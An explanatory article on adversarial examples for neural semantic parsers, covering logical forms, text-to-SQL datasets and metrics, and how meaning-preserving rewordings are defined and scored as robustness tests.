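# Adversarial Examples for Neural Semantic Parsers: Meaning-Preserving Perturbations as a Test of Robustness

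## What a semantic parser does and how its output is marked

A semantic parser translates an utterance, usually a question or a command, into a logical form, which is a formal expression of the utterance's meaning that a machine can run. Logical forms are written in languages such as SQL (the standard language for querying databases) or lambda calculus (a notation for functions). Semantic parsers let people query a database without knowing SQL. Since about 2016, most new parsers have been neural networks that learn from pairs of utterances and logical forms. Such a parser can get a question right but fail on a rewording with the same meaning. Researchers study these failures as "adversarial examples", a term borrowed from image recognition.

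### One question, its logical form and its answer

GeoQuery, a collection of questions about US geography, includes the question "what is the capital of the state with the largest population density". Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, print the logical form that the dataset records for it:

```
(capital:c (argmax $1 (state:t $1) (density:i $1)))
```

It reads from the inside out. `$1` is a variable. `(state:t $1)` is true when `$1` is a state, and `(density:i $1)` gives its population density as a number. `argmax` picks the state with the highest density, and `capital:c` returns that state's capital. The dataset records this form as the correct one, so it is called the gold logical form for the question.

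The same request in SQL needs a query inside a query. The version below follows the pattern of the SQL for "what state is the biggest" in *Generating Data for Symbolic Language with Large Language Models* (2023):

```
SELECT capital FROM state
WHERE density = (SELECT MAX(density) FROM state);
```

Now take a toy database with a single table, `state`, and three rows of rounded figures (density in people per square mile):

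| state_name | capital | population | density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Juneau | 700,000 | 1 |
| New Jersey | Trenton | 9,300,000 | 1,260 |
| Texas | Austin | 29,100,000 | 110 |

The inner query returns 1,260, and the outer query finds the row with that density and returns Trenton. This result is the query's denotation on this database. Deleting the New Jersey row changes the denotation to Austin but leaves the logical form unchanged.

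A database's schema consists of the names and structure of its tables and columns. To write the SQL, a parser has to match words in the utterance to parts of the schema, a job called schema linking. "Capital" and "state" are easy to match here, but "population density" is a little harder because its first word is also the name of the wrong column. Bigger schemas contain more difficult cases. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), gives the example of "name", which in a film database could mean the actor's name or the director's.

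### How a neural parser produces a logical form

Write x for the utterance and y for the logical form. A neural parser is a model of p(y|x), the probability of y given x. It builds y out of tokens (brackets, variables, names of functions) and multiplies their probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

*Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention* (Dong and Lapata, 2016) describes a design that many later parsers share. One network, the encoder, reads the words of the utterance and turns them into vectors. A second network, the decoder, starts from those vectors and produces the logical form token by token, using the tokens it has already produced. An attention mechanism reweights the input word vectors at each step, so the step that produces `density:i` can draw mostly on "population density". Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of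 the gold logical forms. At test time the parser takes the most probable token at each step, because scoring every possible logical form would be impractical.

The gold form for the running question has fifteen tokens. If the decoder gave each token a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole form would be about 0.86. One wrong token is also enough to make the answer wrong. For example, replacing `argmax` with `argmin` produces a valid query for the capital of the least populated state.

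These parsers learned from little data, which affects how they handle unfamiliar wording. Dong and Lapata dropped any word that occurred only once in training from the input vocabulary. About 92% of the city names in GeoQuery's training set appeared fewer than four times, so they replaced names and numbers with placeholders before parsing and put them back afterwards. Without that step, accuracy on GeoQuery fell from 84.6% to 68.6%.

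Nothing in this design guarantees a well-formed output. A decoder that emits tokens freely has to memorise, among other things, which brackets belong together. On GeoQuery's short forms it mostly manages. On harder SQL it did not: Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, tried basic models of this kind and found that in the vast majority of cases they produced queries with grammatical errors. Dong and Lapata's own remedy was a decoder that generates the outer level of the logical form first and then each bracketed part, which brought GeoQuery accuracy to 87.1%. In a later parser, Coarse2Fine, which Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Coarse-to-Fine Decoding for Neural Semantic Parsing*, introduced, the decoder first writes a sketch a of the logical form without variables and arguments, and a second decoder fills in the details:

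p(y | x) = p(a | x) × p(y | x, a)

By their rules the sketch for the running question is `(capital:c (argmax#1 state:t@1 density:i@1))`, where the numbers record how much is missing.

Other parsers use a grammar of the target language to restrict the decoder to legal continuations at each step. TranX, which Huang and colleagues tested alongside Coarse2Fine and a plain encoder-decoder with attention, uses grammar rules to keep its output valid. So does PICARD, a text-to-SQL system that *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) classes as a single pass under grammar-level constraints. Valid output can still be wrong. For example, `(argmax $0 (capital:t $0) (density:i $0))` is legal, but it returns the capital city that is itself most densely populated.

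A large language model can turn a question into a query without any training on question-query pairs, given a prompt that contains the schema and the question. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, used a minimal prompt that lists every table with its column names, then gives the question and any background hint that came with it. For query languages other than SQL, the prompt can list functions instead. A GeoQuery prompt in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing* (2023) explains each function in a short comment, such as "given a set of cities, return those that are capitals" for `capital(items)`. Developers also fine-tune language models on text-to-SQL data, or chain several calls in which the model drafts, runs and repairs a query.

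A prompted model again generates tokens freely, and some of its SQL fails to run. Beskorovainyi sent the database's error message back to the model for repair, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points for models in the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama families. Adding a separate schema-linking step, which trims the list of tables before the model sees it, did not help significantly in any of the tests, and one simple word-matching version lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by 4.2 points. Other researchers report gains from schema linking, so its value is still disputed. With or without this step, the model has to link words to columns, even if only in its internal computation.

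### The datasets

Five datasets recur in this research.

| Dataset | Subject | Size | Logical forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | US geography | 880 questions | first Prolog, later also lambda calculus and SQL |
| ATIS | flight booking | 5,410 questions | lambda calculus, also SQL |
| Jobs | job listings | 640 questions | Prolog-style queries |
| Spider | 200 databases in 138 domains | 10,181 questions | SQL |
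| BIRD | 95 databases in 37 professional domains | 12,751 questions | SQL |

GeoQuery, ATIS and Jobs each concern a single database, and parsers were doing well on them by 2018. The parser in *Exploiting Rich Syntactic Information for Semantic Parsing with Graph-to-Sequence Model* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) scored 88.1% on GeoQuery, 85.9% on ATIS and 91.2% on Jobs. Yu and colleagues thought scores like these overstated the parsers' ability. In the older datasets, each logical form has roughly four to ten phrasings, and the same form can appear in both the training and the test questions. They counted 877 questions in GeoQuery but only 247 distinct SQL queries. A parser can therefore do well by memorising queries and choosing the right one for each question.

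The Spider dataset keeps whole databases out of training, so parsers are tested on unfamiliar schemas. The best model its creators tried got 12.4% of the test questions right. They avoided ambiguous questions and questions that need outside knowledge, and they rewrote cryptic column names such as "stu_id" as ordinary words.

BIRD, introduced by Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, restores much of the messiness of real data. It has 33.4 gigabytes of data with awkward real-world values, and it supplies hints where a question needs them, for instance that "center" in a basketball database means `pos = C`. GPT-4 reached 54.89% with the hints and 34.88% without them, while people reached 92.96% with them and 72.37% without. Dave and colleagues give 81.67% as the strongest published result.

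### Exact match and execution accuracy

Exact match marks a prediction as correct if it has the same form as the gold logical form. It needs no database and takes almost no time, and Huang and colleagues use it as their standard measure, but it marks some correct answers wrong. Their paper shows what TranX produced when "what is" in the running question was changed to "what are". The `argmax` part matched the gold form, but instead of applying `capital:c`, the function that returns a state's capital, TranX wrote a lambda expression that collects everything that is a capital (`capital:t`) and lies in the state that `argmax` picks out (`loc:t`). On the toy table's facts the result is Trenton, and the expression will agree with the gold form on any database in which each state contains its own capital and no other. Exact match still marks it wrong, and the paper lists it among the parser's errors.

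Yu and colleagues relaxed the rule for SQL. Their scorer splits each query into clauses and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so swapping two conditions no longer affects the score. It also ignores values, so a query about Ohio can pass when the question is about Texas. Correct queries still fail if their structure differs from that of the gold query. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) gives an example in which the gold query sorts transcript dates from latest to earliest and takes the first, while the predicted query selects the maximum date.

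Execution accuracy looks only at results. The scorer runs the predicted and the gold query on the test database and accepts the prediction if the two denotations are the same. If Vₙ is the gold result for question n, V̂ₙ the predicted one, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the score over N questions is

EX = (1/N) × Σ 1[Vₙ = V̂ₙ]

The trouble with this measure is luck. Suppose a parser falls into the trap in "population density" and writes

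```
SELECT capital FROM state
WHERE population = (SELECT MAX(population) FROM state);
```

On the three-row table, the wrong query returns Austin and is marked incorrect. Without the Texas row, New Jersey has both the largest population and the highest density, so the same query returns Trenton and is marked correct.

Zhong and colleagues measured how often each kind of mistake happens, using a stricter test that runs both queries on many generated databases. Across 21 systems on Spider, matching by clauses wrongly rejected 2.6% of predictions on average. Execution on the one database that came with each question wrongly accepted 6.5%, rising to 11.0% on the hardest questions. Scores also depend on how the scorer compares rows. BIRD's official script compares them as sets, so it ignores their order and any repeats. Beskorovainyi first used a scorer that counted repeats, and switching to the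 official script raised the same models' scores by 3.6 to 5.5 points.

Exact match and execution accuracy differ widely for prompted language models. Su and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4 three worked examples and then the Spider test questions. Both models scored about 20% on exact match, but 51% and 66% on execution accuracy. A model that has not trained on Spider is unlikely to write SQL in the style of Spider's annotators. In a test that rewords questions, a model that switches from one correct query to another may therefore lose a point under exact match but not under execution accuracy.

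Both measures also depend on the gold query being correct. Dave and colleagues report that recent expert audits found annotation errors in more than half of the examined items of BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller version of BIRD, and that these errors were enough to change the ranking of systems.

### Adversarial examples for image classifiers

Adversarial examples first came up in computer vision, with networks that assign a label to a picture. Someone adds noise to an image, too faint for a person to notice, and the network's prediction becomes false. In outline, let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to image x, and suppose it is right. Let δ be a change to the pixels whose size stays below a bound ε, set low enough that people see no difference. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

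f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

A change too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel a photograph of a cat. The photograph still shows a cat, so nobody has to check whether the correct label has changed.

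## Why a change of one word defeats the usual definition of an adversarial example

### The definition for images and the assumption behind it

The bound ε limits what an attacker may do to an image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, apply it to every pixel separately, so the images within reach form a small "ball" around x. The attacker picks the δ that makes the model's loss L, its penalty for a wrong answer, as large as possible. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to keep that worst case small on average over the labelled images (x, y):

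min over θ of E [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker changes x to x + δ but keeps the label y. The formula penalises every answer except y, which is fair only if y is still correct for every input in the ball.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains how this assumption arose. Let O(x) be the true label of x, the one people would give it. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x* designed so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). Applying this definition directly requires finding O(x*) for every altered input, so researchers usually start from an image x that the model classifies correctly and look for an x* inside the ball with f(x*) ≠ f(x). This test leaves out O, which is safe as long as O(x*) = O(x) for every x* in the ball.

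This assumption can fail even for images. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, on 87% of test images, to keep the correct original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then altered digits within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by an automatic method and on 12% of those altered by hand. It was keeping the original label, as guaranteed, after that label had become wrong.

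Tramèr and colleagues show that building a distance measure that fixes this problem is as hard as solving the task itself. If a distance always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone who had it could classify a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. For semantic parsing, such a distance would have to group questions by their logical forms, which is most of a parser's job.

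Image researchers accept the ball as a rough measure of visual similarity. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it a proxy and describe resistance to attacks inside it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The ball lets researchers compare methods numerically, and an image's correct label rarely changes when ε is small enough.

### What goes wrong with text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. An attacker also can't move from "largest" to "smallest" in tiny steps, as they could between two shades of grey.

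Researchers also do not agree on how to measure distance. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies the image definition to language models unchanged, requiring f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε. It does not specify d, noting only that for text it often reflects semantic similarity. Changed letters are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" alters one word and changes the meaning. They also garble the line, using "conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's", which changes many more letters, but a patient reader can still recover the original.

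The most damaging difference between images and text is that sentences that differ by only a word or two often need different answers. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, studied systems that answer questions about a paragraph. They point out that a slightly altered photograph still shows the same thing, whereas "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" state different facts, and a system that treats them as equivalent is making a mistake. Because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, Jia and Liang left the existing text alone and added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Their method needs a passage separate from the question, whereas a semantic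 parser usually receives only the question and a schema.

### Why logical forms make it worse

A text classifier has a few labels, and each covers a wide range of sentences. In an example from Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" in a film review that begins "Skip the film" made a sentiment classifier switch from negative to positive. The review is still negative, so the classifier is wrong even if "film" and "films" differ slightly in meaning.

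A logical form has to record much more of what the sentence means. Each of these edits requires a new one:

| Edit to the question | Edit to the logical form |
|---|---|
| "the largest density" → "the smallest density" | `MAX(density)` → `MIN(density)` |
| "flights from Toronto" → "flights to Toronto" | `(from $0 toronto:ci)` → `(to $0 toronto:ci)` |
| "more than 110 people per square mile" → "at least 110 people per square mile" | `density > 110` → `density >= 110` |

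*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), an attack on models that produce text, used a sentiment classifier to check that its edits had kept the meaning. Every row of the table would pass this check, because none of the changes would affect a sentiment label.

The edit in the last row is hard to detect even from the answers. On the three-state toy table, where Texas has a density of 110, "more than 110" returns New Jersey and "at least 110" returns New Jersey and Texas. With a limit of 100, both questions return the same two states, so a parser that missed the edit would pass an execution-accuracy test on that database.

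The argument against the image definition starts with an utterance x that the parser f gets right, so f(x) = y, where y is the gold logical form for x. Someone then edits x into x′.

1. If the edit changes the meaning, a different logical form y′ is correct for x′.
2. A parser that outputs y′ for x′ is right.
3. Its output has changed, since f(x′) = y′ and f(x) = y.
4. A changed output is therefore not enough to show an error, however small the edit.

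Huang and colleagues make this argument and conclude that adversarial examples based on meaning-changing perturbations "are not well defined", but the argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The broad definition, f(x′) ≠ O(x′), still makes sense after a meaning-changing edit, and some tests use such edits on purpose. However, comparing the new output with the old one no longer works as a shortcut, so someone has to supply the correct logical form for each edited question.

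The shortcut also misses real errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, reproduce a case from Google's translation service in October 2020. The service translated "John Biden just win the election" into Chinese correctly. When a user changed "win" to "lost", the translation still said that Biden had won. Because the output did not change, this error is not an adversarial example under the image definition.

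### How often the assumption fails in machine translation

Like semantic parsing, translation turns a sentence into a long, structured output, and a change in the input often calls for a change in the output. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this problem for translation in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, which examines attacks that try to make a chosen word appear in a translation or vanish from it. Such attacks depend on what they call the label-preserving assumption, that the edited sentence still means what the original meant. In one of their examples, the attack removes "working" from the English sentence, so the translator is right to leave out the Chinese word for "work".

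Wu and colleagues ran several attacks on 1,418 English sentences and used a bilingual dictionary to look for cases like this. One attack, Targeted Flips, succeeded 45.6% of the time, but 67.7% of its successes were invalid. Across the attacks, the share of invalid successes ranged from 25% to 68%, and the attack with the lowest share succeeded less than 1% of the time. The true shares are probably higher, because the dictionary check covers only the chosen word and misses other changes of meaning.

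A single output can also mix a correct change with an error. *TransFool* (2023), another attack on translation, changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in an English sentence. The French translation correctly replaced "l'Oregon" with "le Québec", but also dropped the words "The most eager is". A comparison with the original French translation counts both differences as errors.

### Preserve the meaning of the input, destroy the meaning of the output

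Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed the best-known revision of the usual definition in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. Sequence-to-sequence models turn one string of words or symbols into another, as translators and many semantic parsers do. Under their criterion, an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source (the input) and destroy the meaning of the target (the output). They note that without the first requirement, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid perturbation of "he's very adversarial".

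They turn the criterion into numbers as follows. Let x be the source sentence, y its reference translation, and y_M the translation that model M produces. A hat marks the attacked versions: x̂ is the edited source and ŷ_M is the model's translation of it. The source similarity s_src(x, x̂) measures how much of the meaning survived the edit, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the output side, s_tgt measures how close a translation is to the reference. The target relative score decrease is

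d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M)] / s_tgt(y, y_M)

or 0 if the translation of the edited sentence scores at least as well as the first one. Dividing by the original score makes results comparable between languages that are easy and hard to translate. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting s_src and d_tgt separately. Where a single number is necessary, they add them:

S = s_src + d_tgt

An attack succeeds if S > 1, or equivalently if d_tgt > 1 − s_src, which means it destroys more of the output's meaning than of the input's. Suppose an edit leaves a source similarity of 0.80 and lowers the translation score from 0.60 to 0.45. Then d_tgt is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 and S is 1.05, so the attack narrowly succeeds.

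The formulas leave open how to measure similarity. Michel and colleagues treat human judgement as the standard and propose six levels:

| Rating | The two sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | mean completely different things, or one is meaningless |
| 1 | share a topic but differ in meaning |
| 2 | differ in some key information |
| 3 | share the key information but differ in details |
| 4 | mean essentially the same, with some unnatural wording |
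| 5 | mean essentially the same, and both are well formed |

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so they looked for an automatic substitute. BLEU counts shared sequences of words. METEOR also recognises word stems and synonyms. chrF counts shared sequences of characters, so it gives partial credit for a misspelling or a different ending. Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and attacked French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English reference and machine translations. Two people rated each pair and a third settled disagreements. The correlations with these ratings were:

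| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

They chose chrF, although its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. Even chrF is a loose guide to the ratings, since its correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of their variation.

### Attacks with and without a constraint on meaning

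Michel and colleagues then attacked systems that translate French, German and Czech into English. Each attack replaces three words in the source sentence, choosing replacements that push up the following quantity:

L_adv = Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | x̂, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

The attack looks for word replacements that make the model more likely to go wrong at each step, given that its output so far is correct. Testing every word in every position would take too long, so the attack uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement.

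There were three versions of the attack. The unconstrained version can use any word in the vocabulary. The kNN ("k nearest neighbours") version must choose one of the ten words closest to the original in the model's own word vectors. CharSwap swaps letters inside a word to produce a misspelling that the model has never seen. For the French "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building"), kNN with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), and CharSwap with "Puorquoi".

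For one French-to-English system the results were:

| Attack | Source chrF (s_src) | Target decrease (d_tgt) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| kNN | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| CharSwap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unconstrained attack damages the translation most, but it damages the source just as much. Across all twelve combinations of language and model, S for CharSwap was always above 1, ranging from 1.03 to 1.10. The unconstrained attack exceeded 1 only once, by 0.005, and kNN never did. kNN is probably weak because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, antonyms can lie as close together in word-vector space as synonyms do. The choice of measure also matters, since chrF favours misspellings. By METEOR, kNN preserved the source better than CharSwap in Czech and German.

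Edits that change the meaning also make bad training data. Michel and colleagues trained a French-to-English system only on sentences from the unconstrained attack, each paired with the original sentence's translation. Many of these translations no longer matched the edited sentences, and the system's chrF score on ordinary sentences fell from 55.7 to 53.4. Training on CharSwap sentences left the score at 55.6 and reduced the damage from CharSwap attacks by a third.

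The two-part criterion is also used outside translation. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies it to language models that classify text, counting a perturbed sentence as adversarial if it keeps the original meaning but the model misclassifies it.

### "Largest" becomes "smallest"

For a semantic parser, the criterion depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Two edits of the question "what is the capital of the state with the largest population density" illustrate this. The chrF scores below use the standard settings, which count sequences of one to six characters and ignore spaces. The human ratings are estimates based on Michel and colleagues' scale.

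| Edited question | Correct logical form | chrF | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is the capital of the state with the smallest population density | new, with `argmin` | 0.88 | 2 |
| name the capital of the most densely populated state | old, with `argmax` | 0.44 | 5 |

The question with the opposite meaning has twice as much character overlap with the original as the question with the same meaning. In the French data, 90% of the pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 0.78. The "smallest" question scores well above that, while the true rewording scores far below it. The sentences in each French pair had the same structure and differed in at most three words, so the 0.78 figure can't be used to judge free rewording.

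Now suppose that a parser answers the "smallest" question correctly:

```
(capital:c (argmin $1 (state:t $1) (density:i $1)))
```

On the toy table this returns Juneau, which is correct. But the formula for d_tgt compares the new output with the old reference, which contains `argmax`. Under exact match the score drops from 1 to 0, so d_tgt = 1 and S = 0.88 + 1 = 1.88 out of 2, which makes the correct parse look like a nearly perfect attack. If the parser had ignored the edit and repeated the old logical form, d_tgt would have been 0 and the error would have gone unnoticed.

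A human rating of source similarity would catch this. A rating of 2 on a scale of 0 to 5 gives a similarity of 0.4, far too low for an edit that is supposed to preserve meaning. But adding d_tgt gives S = 1.4, which still exceeds 1 because any failure under exact match adds a full point. Michel and colleagues advise adapting the threshold when the output is simply right or wrong. A sensible threshold here is 1.8, which requires a rating of at least 4. With human ratings, the "smallest" question then fails, and a wrong parse of the true rewording passes with S = 2. With chrF, the "smallest" question passes at 1.88 and the wrong parse of the rewording fails at 1.44.

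Changing the chrF threshold does not help. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) counts an edit as meaning-preserving if its similarity to the original exceeds a cut-off η. Any η low enough to admit the true rewording, which scores 0.44, also admits the edit with "smallest", which scores 0.88.

Another solution is to stop using the old reference. Zhang and colleagues translate the edited sentence into the other language and back, then compare the result with the edited sentence. If the round trip loses much more of the edited sentence than of the original, they count the edit as adversarial, so nobody has to write a new reference. Lai and colleagues object that the second translator may be at fault. In their example, an edit changes "huge" to "light" in a Chinese sentence; the English translation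 is good, but the translation back into Chinese loses the meaning. They add a second round trip, starting from the target side, to screen out such cases. For a semantic parser, this kind of test would need a reliable model for turning logical forms back into questions and a way to decide whether the returned question means the same as the input question.

### Graded meaning and exact logical forms

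Michel and colleagues' formulas treat meaning as a matter of degree. This suits translation, where a slightly altered sentence may deserve a slightly altered translation, and a flawed translation may still be useful. It suits queries less well. "More than 110" and "at least 110" arguably belong at level 3, the same key information with different details, but a query for "more than 110" is wrong for a question that asks for "at least 110". Even if the average similarity across a test set is high, each question with a changed detail is paired with the wrong gold logical form.

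The wording of the question raters are asked matters for the same reason. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked about "similarity" may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words. They instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed a minimum average of 4. Two well-known attacks on text classifiers, both designed to replace words with synonyms, averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

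People may judge two utterances to have "essentially" the same meaning even when one changes a comparison or drops a condition that matters to a parser. The source side needs a yes-or-no test of whether the old logical form is still correct for the new utterance, so Huang and colleagues require the two utterances to have exactly the same meaning.

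## Defining a meaning-preserving perturbation and an adversarial example for a parser

### The formal definition

Huang and colleagues build their definition in two steps. They first collect the rewordings of an utterance for which its old logical form is still correct, and then pick out the ones that a particular parser gets wrong. Let x be an utterance, y its gold logical form and x̂ an edited version of x. The first set is

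S_perturb(x, y) = { (x̂, y) : x̂ ∈ B(x) and o(x̂) = y }

Each member of the set pairs a new utterance x̂ with the logical form of the original utterance x. B(x) contains every edit of x that the tester allows, and o is an ideal parser, which gives every utterance its correct logical form. A pair belongs to the set if x̂ is an allowed edit and the original logical form is still correct for it. In that case, x̂ is a meaning-preserving perturbation of x.

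The second set contains the adversarial examples for a real parser f:

S_adv(x, y) = { (x̂, y) ∈ S_perturb(x, y) : f(x̂) ≠ y }

For a whole dataset D, they merge the sets for all its examples into S_perturb(D) and do the same for the adversarial examples.

Image researchers used the ball around x both to limit the attacker and to keep the label fixed. Here B(x) limits the attacker and o keeps the label fixed, so the edits don't have to be small. "Name the capital of the most densely populated state" therefore qualifies as a perturbation of the running question, but the version with "smallest" does not.

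S_perturb does not depend on f, so researchers can build one test set and run every parser on it, but they must determine S_adv separately for each parser.

The ideal parser gives an utterance its correct logical form, just as O(x) gave an image its true label. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls such a source of noise-free labels an "oracle". *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) restricts the oracle to images that look realistic to people. A similar limit makes sense for parsing, because an utterance too garbled to mean anything has no correct logical form. Such an utterance can't satisfy o(x̂) = y, so it is excluded from the set.

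Song and colleagues also drop the starting image, as the broad definition f(x*) ≠ O(x*) does, and call the results "unrestricted" adversarial examples. For a parser, the equivalent is letting B(x) contain every possible utterance. S_perturb(x, y) would then contain every way of asking for y, and S_adv(x, y) would contain the ones that the parser parses incorrectly.

Nobody has an ideal parser o, so human judges have to stand in for it. Huang and colleagues had crowd workers vote on the riskier kinds of edit.

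### Six rewordings of one question

Huang and colleagues illustrate their edits with the question "what state is the largest in population". In GeoQuery's notation its logical form y is

```
(argmax $0 (state:t $0) (population:i $0))
```

This returns Texas on the three-state toy table. They use six kinds of edit, some of which involve function words (grammatical words such as "the", "in" and "is"). The example in the deletion row below is an illustration with "the" removed, and the other five examples come from their paper.

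| Edit | Edited utterance | Is y still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a function word | in what state is the largest in population | probably, though the sentence is broken |
| Delete a function word | what state is largest in population | yes |
| Replace function words | what state is the largest among population | yes, if the reader is generous |
| Replace another word | what state is the most in population | yes, if the reader is generous |
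| Translate into another language and back | state with the largest population | yes |
| Reorder | the largest population is in what state | yes, on the natural reading |

The insertion is the most doubtful of the six. "In what state is the largest in population" could be a question about the largest city with the word "city" missing, and its answer would then be the state that contains that city. The formula doesn't allow for degrees of certainty, so someone has to decide whether the pair is in the set.

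An allowed edit can also fall outside the set. Replacing "population" with "area" gives a question whose logical form needs `area:i`, so o(x̂) ≠ y. A parser's mistakes on the new question are therefore not adversarial examples under this definition.

Suppose a parser gets five of the six rewordings right but answers the reordered one with `density:i` in place of `population:i`, so its query returns New Jersey. Its S_adv then has one member, the reordered question paired with y. Another parser might handle the reordering but fail on "among". Some failures are common to several parsers. When Huang and colleagues changed "what are the major river in ohio" to "what are the main river in ohio", all three of their parsers left out `major:t`, the condition that the river is major.

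### How the formula differs from the paper's own description

Huang and colleagues state two conditions in prose, and neither quite matches the formula. The perturbed utterances must have "exactly the same meanings as the original ones according to human judgements", and the parser must get them wrong "consistently".

The formula compares logical forms without considering the meaning of x, which matters when the gold logical form leaves out part of the utterance. For example, the gold logical form for the ATIS request "show me the nonstop flight and fare from toronto to st. petersburg" describes nonstop flights between the two cities but omits the fare. If someone deletes "and fare", people would say that the meaning has changed, so the shortened request fails the prose condition. It still satisfies the formula because y is the correct logical form for it.

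The opposite happens with an edit that Huang and colleagues actually made, repeating the word "from". People can see that the request is the same, but an ideal parser would include the fare, which y omits, so o(x̂) ≠ y and the formula excludes the pair. The paper lists it as an adversarial example because all three parsers added a condition about the fare and so failed to match y. The formula works as intended only if o(x) = y, meaning that the dataset's annotators labelled the original correctly. This is a substantial assumption, given the annotation errors that auditors have found in BIRD Mini-Dev.

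"Consistently" is harder to interpret, because a single wrong output is enough to satisfy f(x̂) ≠ y. The word adds nothing if it refers to repeated runs of a trained parser that always picks the most probable token, since the output is the same every time. It might refer to copies of the parser trained from different random starts, or to several rewordings of the same question, and either reading would shrink the set. *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (Zhuo, Li and colleagues, 2023) restates the definition for a prompted language model and drops the word. It also sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its outputs are, to 0. At higher temperatures f(x̂) varies from run to run, and one failure may be due to chance. A definition for that case would have to use probabilities, for example by requiring that the model fail more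 often on x̂ than on x.

The formula also does not require f(x) = y, a condition many readers will take for granted. Song and colleagues do require the classifier to classify the original image correctly in their definition of ordinary adversarial images. Without this condition, a parser that gets every question wrong has S_adv = S_perturb, and all its failures count as adversarial even though the rewording caused none of them. If B(x) allows x to be left unchanged, even an ordinary mistake on x is an adversarial example. Huang and colleagues address the problem in one of their metrics but do not change the definition.

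### Correct, unchanged, or correct both times

Huang and colleagues describe a robust parser in two ways within a few lines. It turns all utterances, perturbed or not, into correct logical forms, and its predictions are invariant to meaning-preserving perturbations. These are different properties, and a third is easy to confuse with them:

- correctness on the rewording: f(x̂) = y
- invariance: f(x̂) = f(x)
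- correctness on both: f(x) = y and f(x̂) = y

| Output for x | Output for x̂ | Correct on x̂ | Invariant | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | yes | yes | yes |
| right | wrong | no | no | no |
| wrong | right | yes | no | no |
| wrong | the same wrong form | no | yes | no |
| wrong | a different wrong form | no | no | no |

If only one logical form counts as correct, a parser is correct on both the original and the rewording exactly when it is correct on the rewording and gives the same output for both. But if the scorer accepts several equivalent queries, the parser can give different outputs and still be correct on both.

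Invariance is practical to test because nobody needs to know the right answer. *MT-TEQL* (Ma and Wang, 2020) applies this idea from software testing to text-to-SQL parsers. To test a program that computes sines, one can check that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for many values of x without knowing any of the sines. Similarly, MT-TEQL makes changes that should not affect the query, such as putting "tell me" in front of a question or shuffling the columns of a table, and reports an error whenever the new SQL differs from the old. It produced 62,430 test cases from 1,034 Spider questions.

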